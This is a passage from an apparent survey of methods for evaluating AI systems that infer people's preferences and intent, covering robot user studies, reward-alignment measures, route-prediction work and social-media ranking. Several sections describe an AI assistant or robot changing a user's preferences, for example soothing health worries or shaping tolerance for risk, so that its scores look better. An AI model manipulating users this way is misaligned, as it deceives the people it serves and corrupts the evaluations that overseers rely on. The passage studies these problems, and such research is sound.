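The system does best under the first rule by leaving Bob alone, whereas the other two rules reward it for changing him. Tests of intent inference have the same problem. A system that concluded on the first day that Bob disliked conspiracy theories would be right about his initial preference but wrong about his final one.

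Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition separates influence from an ordinary change of mind, but a record of what the person did may not show which occurred. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to order fast food anyway. She may have changed her mind by herself, or the assistant may have spent weeks soothing her worries about her health. Determining which happened would require evidence about what Alice, or people like her, would have wanted without the assistant.

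Influence can also be welcome. Bob's numbers could equally describe a child who hates the first few piano lessons and then comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our view of the influence even when the mathematics stays the same. They compared eight rules for deciding which preferences count. Each rule either allowed influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing. Their examples are invented, so the analysis shows why changing preferences are a problem but not how often AI systems change them.

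### What a single answer key would record

The coffee robot's user could prefer the detour on Monday and the direct path on Tuesday for several reasons, each with different consequences for a fixed answer key.

If the user still minds about the laptop and misclicked on Tuesday, the difference is noise. A fixed key is then appropriate, and repeating the question makes the key more accurate and helps set a realistic limit on how well any system could score.

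The user may instead have constructed both answers when asked. Perhaps Monday's question mentioned spills and Tuesday's mentioned cold coffee. Asking Monday's question a hundred times would give a precise answer key, but only for Monday's wording. A robot that scored well would have learned to predict how the user answers that question, which might not help when nobody has mentioned spills. Researchers could word the question in several ways and report a separate score for each. If the answers always leaned towards the detour, they could reasonably record a weak preference for it. If the answers depended only on the wording, the key should allow for "no settled preference", so that the robot doesn't get credit for matching an arbitrary answer.

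If the user really did stop worrying about the laptop overnight, both answers were true when the user gave them. The answer key therefore needs to record the date of each answer. Otherwise, a robot tested on Tuesday against Monday's answer would lose points for noticing the change.

The robot could also have caused the change, for instance by carrying the cup over the laptop many times without a spill until the user stopped minding. A key collected afterwards would match the robot's behaviour partly because the robot had shaped it, so a high score could reflect persuasion as well as learning. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask the user about their preferences before the robot arrived and follow similar people who didn't have a robot. They would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later preference should count, which they can't settle by measuring the user's preferences.

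## User studies in which people bring their own aims

When participants decide for themselves where a robot should put the dishes, researchers have no assigned goal to compare the robot's inference with. They must instead ask the participant to judge what the robot learned, or compare the inference with something the participant says or does later. Neither method requires anyone to write down a true reward, but a participant's judgment, later choice and intent can all differ.

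### Asking participants to judge the robot

In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) had ten people teach a robot arm to stack dishes, mark targets on a table and sort objects onto shelves. For each task, the robot asked eight questions. Each question showed two movements, and the participant picked one or answered "I don't know". The robot then played back the movement it predicted the participant would like best, and the participant rated on a seven-point scale how well it matched what they wanted.

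Each participant taught the robot every task twice. In one version, the robot asked the questions that would teach it the most. In the other, its questions were also meant to show the participant what it had already learned. For example, a robot that had learned where the dishes should go but not how high to carry them might show two movements at different heights that both ended in the right place. Participants found these questions significantly easier to answer and more revealing, but their ratings of the final movement did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.233).

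Habibian and colleagues conclude that both versions learned the participants' preferences. The p-value alone doesn't establish this, because two robots that had both learned badly could also get similar ratings, and ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the ratings can reflect things that a correlation with the researchers' weights would miss. A participant who hated the clatter of plates could rate the robot lower for it, even if the reward function had no term for noise.

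The main weakness is that participants judged one movement per task. Suppose one robot has learned to stay near the table and another to stay away from the lamp above it. Both might carry the plates along the same low path and get the same rating, and the difference would appear only when someone moved the lamp.

A follow-up study tested how well people can tell what a robot has learned. Ten new participants answered 12 questions from the robot about which cup it should pick up, which shelf it should use, and whether the cup should go at the front or the back. Habibian and colleagues had deliberately prevented the robot from learning anything about the cup. After questions chosen only for the information they gave the robot, participants were unsure about all three preferences, including the two it had learned. After questions that revealed more of what the robot had learned, they correctly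 identified that it hadn't learned which cup to pick up. Judging a robot from its questions is probably harder than judging a finished movement, but other studies could also plant a fault. If participants miss it, their approval is weak evidence that there are no others.

The same ten people also taught a robot to stack dishes and decided when it was ready to work alone. They typically stopped after about six questions when the robot asked the revealing ones, but answered all 12 of the others without ever trusting the robot enough to stop. Habibian and colleagues also calculated when each robot was actually ready by checking when its behaviour came close enough to the participant's preferences. This calculation gave no clear answer for one participant because their preferences kept changing.

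The movements a robot shows people while learning their preferences can affect how much it seems to have learned. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked 14 people how they liked a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and how a social robot called Blossom should gesture to express happiness, sadness and anger. No gesture is the correct way to express sadness, so nobody had to tell participants what to prefer. They spent five minutes on each task, ranking three movements at a time. Each person used three algorithms, one per task, and then rated them.

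The table compares these ratings with an earlier simulation, in which the researchers knew the users' weights. Recovery is the average cosine similarity between the true and estimated weights over 30 rankings, for simulated users with eight weights.

| How the algorithm chose movements to show | Recovery in simulation | Ease of use (0–8) | Perceived adaptation (0–8) | Participants' overall ranking (0 = worst, 2 = best) |
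|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 0.848 | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| Increasingly like those ranked highly | 0.834 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Both combined | 0.828 | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

The algorithm that asked the most informative questions recovered the simulated users' weights slightly better than the others, yet participants ranked it last and thought it had adapted least. Its progress is hard to see because it keeps showing people movements they dislike, which it can learn from. The simulated differences are small, and the combined algorithm did best when users had 16 or 32 weights, but the ratings clearly don't measure recovery. Dennler and colleagues wanted to improve the experience of teaching a robot, and the ratings suit that purpose. To find out which algorithm had learned the most, they could have used all three on the same task and let participants compare the final movements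 without knowing which algorithm had produced each.

### Predicting later choices

Instead of asking for a verdict, researchers can set aside some of a person's choices and see whether a system trained on the rest anticipates them. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, did this with PReF, a system that tailors a language model's answers to individual users. It represents a user's reward for answer y to request x as a weighted sum:

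r(x, y) = Σ λⱼ · φⱼ(x, y)

Each φⱼ scores the answer on one dimension, such as how formal it is, and λⱼ is how much the user cares about that dimension. PReF assumes that people choose between two answers according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. It learned its dimensions from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as liking concise answers and liking humorous ones. For a new user, it only has to estimate the weights λⱼ.

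Volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF used the first 15 comparisons to estimate each volunteer's weights, choosing pairs whose outcomes were most uncertain. In the last 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was that answer revised to suit the volunteer. Nobody told the volunteers that the purpose of the comparisons changed halfway through. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

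The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a background in science or technology. The paper reports 28 participants but breaks down individual results for only 25. If the 28 people's 420 choices had been independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The reported margin is about twice that, which suggests that personalisation worked much better for some people than for others. The individual results are consistent with this, since some participants chose the personalised answer almost every time and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the system's few dimensions may have missed what the second group cared about.

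A system can predict a person's later choices well without having found the person's reward. Suppose longer answers in a study also tend to be more formal. The table shows three imaginary users who weight length and formality differently, and the two answers in each pair differ by one unit on each dimension.

| What the user likes | Weights for length and formality | Chance of choosing a long, formal answer over a short, informal one | Chance of choosing a short, formal answer over a long, informal one |
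|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 and 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Formality | 0 and 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Both, half as much | 0.5 and 0.5 | 73% | 50% |

If every comparison is like those in the third column, these users make the same choices, and a system that confuses them will predict the later choices as well as one that doesn't. The mistake would matter when someone asked for a short cover letter. Choosing informative pairs reduces this problem by breaking up such combinations, but only for dimensions the system already has. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that the weights aren't unique. Transforming the dimensions by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every predicted choice the same, so it makes little sense to ask whether PReF found a person's true λ.

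As with FSPO, which people also judged by their own tastes, the win rate may partly reflect generally better answers rather than personalisation. Shenfeld and colleagues always made the personalised answer by revising the standard one, and most people may prefer revised answers. The study does show that 15 comparisons were enough to produce answers that these people chose more often than GPT-4o's.

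### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

Rankings allow researchers to score a reward function directly, even when nobody knows the true one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several behaviours, and the researcher works out how the reward function would rank the same ones. The coefficient is:

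σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀) · (P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their example is a self-driving car with four possible outcomes, one of which is a gamble.

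| Outcome | Total reward | Rank under the reward function | Person's likely rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe trip, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The rankings put five pairs in the same order and differ only on whether gambling is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 100 would reduce the gamble's value to −1 and increase the coefficient to 1.

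However, any penalty above 90 would have the same effect, so cars with penalties of 91 and 10,000 would both get a perfect coefficient on these four outcomes. If the chance of a crash then fell to 1%, the trip would be worth 8.99 to the first car, which would set off, and −90.1 to the second, which would stay parked. A perfect coefficient therefore rules out many reward functions but leaves others that differ on situations the person never ranked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking behaviours that differ as much as possible. In the simple grid game they used, coefficients based on 12 behaviours correlated highly with those based on 1,200.

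The coefficient handles the ambiguity from shaping well. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping a reward never changes the coefficient if the behaviours in each comparison start from the same situations. The coffee robot's rewards A and B, which always lead to the same behaviour, would therefore get the same coefficient.

Inconsistent people are harder to accommodate, because the measure assumes that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every strict ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so the best possible coefficient is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A researcher who saw only the score might try to improve a reward function that already had the highest possible score.

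Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. They gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners a ranking of 12 behaviours from the grid game, presented as an expert's, and asked which of two reward functions matched it better. Participants picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The researchers had generated the ranking from the game's own measure of success, the number of steps for which the agent wasn't hungry, and they used the same measure to decide which choice was correct. The study shows that the coefficient summarises a ranking well, but it doesn't test the case the coefficient was designed for, in which the ranking comes from a person.

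In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the authors supplied the preferences by watching 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips and picking the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights to match those preferences. All eleven could see how much reward their weights gave each clip, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

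The author who judged the clips mainly wanted the craft to land on the pad. That preference was a real person's, but it was as settled as an assigned goal, and the practitioners were working towards someone else's aim. A harder test would use a stakeholder who was less sure what a good result looked like.

The follow-up also adapted the coefficient so that a system can learn from it, replacing each agreement or disagreement with a smooth score, y · tanh(α · (G₁ − G₂)). Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second, G₁ and G₂ are the clips' total rewards, and α sets how sharply the score reacts to a difference between them. Agents trained on a reward learned from the 148 comparisons landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for those trained on the game's built-in reward.

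When an answer strongly contradicts the current estimate, tanh is almost flat, so the answer has very little influence on training. Muslimani and colleagues see this as protection against human error and "hidden context not captured by the reward features". But like RIME's treatment of surprising answers, it could also discard evidence that someone wants something unusual. A system trained this way also needs new comparisons for evaluation, because a high coefficient on the training comparisons shows only that training succeeded.

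### Rules that people write and then override

People often state their aims as rules, and researchers can check whether people stick to the rules they set. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people a map of a simulated industrial site and asked them to write traffic rules for a delivery robot. Participants could draw as many roads, areas to avoid and speed-limit zones as they liked. They made 21 rules on average, ranging from 10 to 38.

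The robot then showed each participant up to 20 pairs of routes. One was the best route so far, which at the start obeyed every rule, and the other often broke a rule to save time. The screen listed each route's travel time and highlighted any broken rules. Participants chose the alternative 44% of the time, and 30 of the 31 did so at least once. Under the original rules, the robot's journeys took 81% longer on average than they would have with no rules. After the comparisons, the figure fell to 55%.

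Wilde and colleagues conclude that people hadn't realised how much time their rules would add. Two of their findings support this. Participants who wrote more rules were more likely to accept routes that broke them, and this link disappeared among the ten people who had used the system before. But some participants may never have meant their rules to be absolute, and the study's design may also have encouraged compromise. Each screen showed a number of seconds next to each route, which made the time saved easy to see, but gave no number for the benefit of a quiet break area. A display that estimated how many pedestrians the robot would disturb might have produced fewer exceptions.

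Scoring against the rules would count nearly half of these choices as errors. Wilde and colleagues instead treat the choices as correct, which implies that many of the rules were mistakes. This is reasonable when the person misjudged how much time a rule would add, but it would be risky when the rule protects somebody else, since the person choosing the faster route might not be the one who has to step out of the way.

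The system assumed that, for each rule, a participant had a fixed minimum time saving for which they would accept a violation. For four of the 31 participants, no set of minimums could explain all the answers. This would happen if, for example, someone let the robot speed through a zone to save 30 seconds on one journey but refused to let it speed through the same zone to save 60 seconds on another. Wilde and colleagues call such feedback inaccurate with respect to their model, but it could be sensible if the second journey passed through the zone at a busier point.

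Some refusals were also ambiguous because the route broke a minor rule and a major one together. Participants explained that they had turned down the combination but would have accepted breaking the minor rule alone, which the system couldn't tell from a single click.

Finally, participants drove the robot by remote control and could follow or ignore their own rules. Their driving could have provided a third source of evidence, independent of the rules and the choice between two routes, but the paper doesn't report how often they broke the rules. If someone drew an area to avoid, rejected routes through it and then steered around it, a researcher could be fairly confident that they cared about avoiding it. Driving can also mislead, since a person may cut a corner because the robot is awkward to steer.

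### Checking a description with the person it describes

Some systems write down their inferences in ordinary language. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from a user's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. A language model guesses the reason for each choice, and the method keeps guesses that help it predict the same person's other choices. It then uses these guesses to write a short persona, and selects a few of the person's past choices as examples.

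Ryan and colleagues tested the method on choices people had already made while talking to chatbots, using records from 131 users of the website Chatbot Arena and about 720 from PRISM. The table shows how often two versions of the language model Llama predicted which answer a user preferred. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error are about 4 percentage points for Chatbot Arena and just over 1 for PRISM.

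| What the model received about the user | Chatbot Arena, smaller model | Chatbot Arena, larger model | PRISM, smaller model | PRISM, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

The scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues made the test hard on purpose, keeping only pairs on which five automated judges strongly disagreed. Examples of past choices improved the larger model's predictions, but adding the persona to those examples did not help further, and the persona alone did no better than no information. Personas seem to have helped the smaller model more, at least on Chatbot Arena. It reached 61.6% there when given both the examples and a persona written with a better prompt, which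 had been developed using the larger model.

Predicting choices is an indirect way to check a description. A persona could describe a plumber as a nurse who values plain language and still predict well, because the plumber does like plain language. A persona could also be entirely true but useless for the comparisons in the test. A choice shows which answer someone preferred but not why, and Ryan and colleagues call this part of the problem preference attribution.

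An alternative is to show people what the system wrote about them. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) takes this approach. Its system observes what a person does on their computer, writes statements about them and gives each a confidence level. The person can then say whether the statements are true, and their answers can also be used to check the confidence levels. If the system assigns 80% confidence to each of 50 statements, about 40 should be true. Even if the other ten are wrong, a system whose confidence levels identify the doubtful statements can ask the person before acting on them.

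People may accept a statement about themselves because it is true of almost everyone. Few office workers would deny that they value their time or sometimes put off difficult tasks. Researchers could measure this effect by mixing in statements written about other participants. If people accepted 80% of the statements written about them and 70% of those written about someone else, most of the apparent accuracy would come from statements too general to be of much help.

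### Using people's own repeat answers as a benchmark

If a system predicts 62% of a person's choices, is that good? The answer depends on how predictable the person is. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had participants answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart. They divided the accuracy of each person's simulation by the rate at which the person repeated their own answers:

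normalised accuracy = share of answers predicted / share of answers repeated

Suppose a system correctly predicts 68 of someone's 100 answers, and the person gives the same answer to 80 of the questions when asked again. The normalised accuracy is 68 / 80, or 0.85. Without the second round, a researcher might attribute all 32 wrong predictions to the system, although using the person's own earlier answers as predictions would have produced 20 errors.

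The formula doesn't account for guessing. With two options per question, random guesses would be right 50% of the time and would score a normalised accuracy of 0.63 for this person. Subtracting 50 from both the system's accuracy and the person's consistency gives (68 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 0.60. By this measure, the system is three-fifths of the way from guessing to matching the person's own consistency.

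A system's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate, which researchers often describe as a ceiling, because the system has to predict only one noisy answer while the repeat rate compares two. Suppose that each time someone chooses between A and B, they pick A with probability p. They will repeat their answer with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.9, they repeat themselves 82% of the time, while a system that always predicts A is right 90% of the time. Dividing 90% by 82% gives the system a normalised accuracy of 1.10.

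The benchmark fails for people who have no preference. If p is 0.5, the person repeats their answer half the time and a system that guesses is also right half the time, so it gets a normalised accuracy of 1, the same as a system that perfectly predicts someone with firm views. The version that subtracts chance gives zero divided by zero, which at least shows that there was nothing to predict. Researchers should therefore report how often people repeated their answers alongside the ratio, preferably for each kind of question.

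The time between the two rounds also matters. After five minutes, people may remember what they said and repeat it to seem consistent, which makes the benchmark too strict. After a year, some will have changed their minds, which makes the benchmark too lenient for a system meant to infer what they want today. Asking people why an answer changed could help, although they may not know.

None of the robot studies above reports such a benchmark. For the personas, it would change how to interpret a score of 62%. If the users would have repeated 70% of their choices, the system closed 60% of the gap between guessing (50%) and the users' own consistency. If they would have repeated 95%, it closed only 27%.

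### Politeness, guesswork and self-knowledge

Study participants often work out what the researchers hope to find and help them find it, which psychologists call a demand effect. For example, someone who has spent an hour teaching a robot may be reluctant to say that it learned nothing when its inventor is in the room.

Comparing two systems removes some of this bias. If politeness adds a point to every rating, the difference between the systems stays the same. Habibian and colleagues also didn't tell participants which version they were using, and had half of them start with each. But participants could see that the two robots asked different kinds of questions, and the people in Dennler's study could see the movements getting better. Hiding a system's name doesn't help much if participants can tell from its behaviour which system the researchers favour.

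Habibian and colleagues also paired each positive statement with a negative one. A participant who politely gives 6 out of 7 to both "The robot's learned behavior matched my preferences" and "The robot did not learn my preferred trajectory" ends up in the middle of the scale, because the second answer is reverse-scored as 2. Answers to these two statements were consistent, with a reliability of 0.92. Answers to the pair about whether the robot improved had a reliability of only 0.25, so they were left out of the analysis. The negative statement in that pair was that the robot kept asking things it already seemed to know. A robot can do that and still improve, so participants may have answered carefully but treated the two statements as separate questions.

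Politeness is less likely to bias a choice between two unlabelled answers, as in PReF. But participants may still want to be consistent. Someone who has picked the funnier answer 15 times may come to think of themselves as a person who likes funny answers and keep picking them. PReF would then predict a habit that its own questions helped create. Testing people a week later would show whether the preference lasted.

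Poor self-knowledge is harder to deal with, since an honest, attentive participant can still be wrong. Wilde's participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour after writing the rules, after the comparisons and after driving. The average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10, even though they had overridden their own rules in nearly half of the comparisons. Asking participants to explain themselves does not reliably solve this problem, because the experiments on swapped answers showed that people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made.

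Showing people the consequences seems to help more. The participants with the most rules became more critical of their own work after seeing the routes, and almost half of all participants said they would have liked to change their rules during the comparisons. Letting them do so would have shown the researchers which rules people withdrew and which route prompted each change.

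## Evidence from deployed systems

Participants in a study know that researchers are watching, even when they pursue their own aims. People driving home or scrolling through a feed have little reason to think about being watched, but the companies whose products they use record what they do. Researchers can infer preferences from some of these records and check whether those preferences predict the rest, as PReF did with a small group of volunteers. A company can also run an A/B test, in which it gives a new system to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of other users.

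### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tracked 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks. They collected more than 100,000 miles of driving and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained their model on a fifth of the rest, and tested it on the other 7,403.

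They assumed that drivers choose between whole routes according to the Boltzmann formula, with each route's cost as a negative reward. The cost is a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the weights so that the model's expected total for each feature equals the drivers' total. Matching totals isn't enough, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues explain in a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008). If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model could match both numbers by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that trip. The formula prevents this by spreading probability over routes as evenly as the totals allow.

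The researchers gave each model the start and destination of a trip and compared its predicted route with the one the driver took.

| How the model predicts the route | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
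| Boltzmann choice between whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning from the drivers clearly helped, but Ziebart and colleagues tested route prediction, which is a different task from the route recommendation they wanted to provide. They used prediction because the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess. A taxi driver also chooses routes for a passenger. A driver who takes a longer road might be avoiding traffic, following the passenger's instructions or increasing the fare, and the recorded positions would be the same in each case.

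### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applies this approach to a road network with about 200 million states. The researchers used trips people made with the app's navigation on during a two-week period, training on 110 million trips and testing on 10 million from different dates. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route, which for the average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments.

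Worldwide, the learned rewards exactly matched 49.6% of car trips. The fastest route matched 38.9%, and a baseline that added hand-set penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads matched 42.8%. The learned rewards improved on this baseline by about 7 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. The average overlap between predicted and actual routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in a smaller set of cities, the relative improvement in exact matches was 24%.

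A match rate of 50% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it sounds, because the system learns one set of rewards per region and can't adapt to each driver. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose between seven routes for a familiar journey under six conditions, such as rush hour and after snow. No route was the favourite of more than eight students (38%) under any condition, so recommending the same route to everyone would have failed to match most students' choices. Fifteen students also changed their choice with the conditions. Google Maps at the time recommended a route that at most two students preferred.

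### Matching the route without knowing the reason

Suppose two drivers avoid a bridge, one because of the toll and the other out of a fear of heights. A system could learn the same large penalty for the bridge from both and predict every trip correctly. If the city abolished the toll, only the first driver would start using the bridge. Trip records from before the change can't distinguish the two drivers unless they include other toll roads or other high bridges.

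The Google Maps results also show that a match rate is weak evidence of how people plan. The researchers fitted rewards under several human models in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the results for the most detailed type of reward function.

| Assumed way of choosing | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| At each turn, consider the best route that follows | 49.9% | 55.5% |
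| At each turn, consider every route that follows | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Consider every route for a limited distance, then only the best one | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The last model did best, and its designers suggest that people may plan in this mixed way. However, it beat the runner-up by only about 0.2 percentage points for each type of vehicle, and neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.051 and 0.122). As with the planners and rewards of Armstrong and Mindermann, different accounts of how people choose can fit the same behaviour almost equally well once each has its own rewards.

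Some of the learned rewards correct errors in the map rather than capture drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the baseline sent drivers on a long detour. People drove through anyway, and from their routes the system learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the penalty. Drivers presumably benefited, but the reward applies only to that segment and would not help the system route drivers if someone locked the gate. The researchers acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

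### Working backwards from an accepted answer

When people write down what they are looking for, researchers have more evidence about their reasons. Kim, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *IPQA*, used 7,730 questions from online forums where people explain their question and later accept an answer. A language model listed the intents in each explanation without seeing the answer. It then split the accepted answer into pieces of information and kept every intent that at least one piece addressed. Kim and colleagues call these the asker's core intents and use them as the answer key.

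This method assumes that people accept an answer when it meets their most important needs, even if it leaves others unmet. The assumption fails if nobody answered the most important part of the question. A traveller who cares most about price might ask about local dishes and cheap places to eat, receive good advice only about the dishes, and accept it out of gratitude. The key would then leave out price. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that good writing, the answerer's apparent authority, timing and other users' votes may also affect which answer people accept. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities as a further check.

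Two graduate students checked 400 examples and rated the labels highly, but they hadn't asked the questions themselves. They reportedly gave identical scores 89.8% of the time on average, and both gave the top score 93.4% of the time. The second figure can't exceed the first if both describe the same ratings, so the 93.4% may cover only the cases in which they agreed.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify core intents from the question and the person's earlier posts. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of guesses that are correct with the share of core intents found. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 with the question alone, 0.43 with the same person's earlier posts added and 0.41 with a stranger's. When the researchers replaced the person's posts with lists of core intents derived from those posts, the score rose to 0.51.

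The researchers interpret this as evidence that people's histories contain stable patterns of intent. That may be true, but the lists also showed the model the answer key's wording and its usual number of intents. Giving the model a stranger's lists would have distinguished between the two explanations, but the researchers used strangers' histories only as unprocessed posts.

Search logs offer a similar check, because a person's next query can reveal what the first one was for. In *BloomIntent*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated possible follow-up queries and compared them with real ones from users' logs. Of the 5% of generated queries that were furthest from the real ones, raters judged 86% plausible. This suggests that the system produces sensible queries even when they differ from the real ones, but not that it identified what each user wanted. The real follow-up may not reflect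 the original intent either, since the first page of results may have given the person a new idea.

### When people engage with things they say they don't want

Predicting what people do helps infer their intent only if they do what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

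Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger. Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Twitter in which the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. An engineer who looked only at time spent would conclude that the algorithm gave people the tweets they wanted, including the political ones.

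The differences in ratings are small, and a survey answer isn't necessarily more accurate than a click. People may say they want calm, informative tweets because it sounds responsible, or they may tire after judging twenty of them. Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated most highly. It contained less anger and fewer partisan attacks than the algorithm's feed, but almost all of the reduction in attacks was in those aimed at the reader's own side. If these answers are sincere, some people want a feed that is hostile only to their opponents, and a system that inferred this wish accurately would give it to them.

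### What A/B tests add

Random assignment can show whether new routes change outcomes for drivers, which predicting logged routes can't. If drivers randomly assigned the new routes arrive earlier than those assigned the old ones, and the groups are large enough, the new routes are probably the cause. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, reports that the learned rewards provided "intuitive wins" for users in live A/B experiments. The account doesn't give the number of users, the outcomes or the size of any effect, so the published evidence for the system is mostly its match rate. A live test would also need an outcome that reflects what drivers want, and the share who follow the suggested route may not, since it could rise simply because the new suggestions are easier to follow.

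Live tests take weeks, so some researchers try to predict their results. Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues (2026) collected 40 past tests of designs for an online shop, half measuring clicks and half measuring subscriptions, for *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*. They turned anonymised records of shoppers' behaviour into 935 personas, then had a language model play each one and rate the old and new designs from 1 to 10. The average ratings correctly predicted the winner in 75% of the click tests and 80% of the subscription tests.

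| What the model received | Click tests | Subscription tests |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 45% | 65% |
| One generic shopper | 40% | 60% |
| 935 personas with demographic details only | 65% | 30% |
| 935 personas based on shoppers' behaviour | 75% | 80% |
| 1,000 personas from public shopping data | 70% | 90% |

Each percentage is based on only 20 tests, so one test changes it by five points. Someone guessing at random would get at least 15 out of 20 right about 2% of the time. The method therefore probably does better than chance, although the researchers chose its question format after comparing four formats on the same tests. When the personas rated each design separately instead of side by side, accuracy fell to 40% and 45%.

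The researchers had also excluded tests without a clear outcome, which removed more than half of roughly 90 candidates. If the method had only guessed on the excluded tests, its accuracy across all the candidates would have been about 62%. A design team would face this broader set, because nobody knows before a test whether the result will be clear. Recording the predictions before running new tests would give a better estimate of the method's usefulness.

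Even perfect predictions would show only which design a population responds to more. Suppose 5.2% of people click on the new design and 5.0% on the old one. A simulation that picks the new design is right even if it mispredicts who will click and why. The personas could all misdescribe the shoppers they are based on, as long as the errors cancelled out. Benomar and colleagues suggest using the method to screen out weak designs before a live test, which doesn't require knowing what any particular shopper wants.

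### Users who correct an assistant

People who work with coding agents often object in writing when something goes wrong. *SWE-chat* sorts these objections into corrections, rejections of the agent's work and reports that something is broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the user had corrected it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers stored in public code repositories. These users have real projects and their own reasons for asking, so the records include unplanned changes of direction that scripted customers don't make.

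A user's objection is good evidence that the agent's work didn't match what the user wanted at that moment, but weaker evidence that the agent misread the original request. Suppose someone asks for a button in the company's colour, the agent makes it blue, and the user replies, "Make it green." The agent may have misread the request and chosen the wrong colour, or it may have understood the request and the user decided, after seeing the blue button, that green would stand out more.

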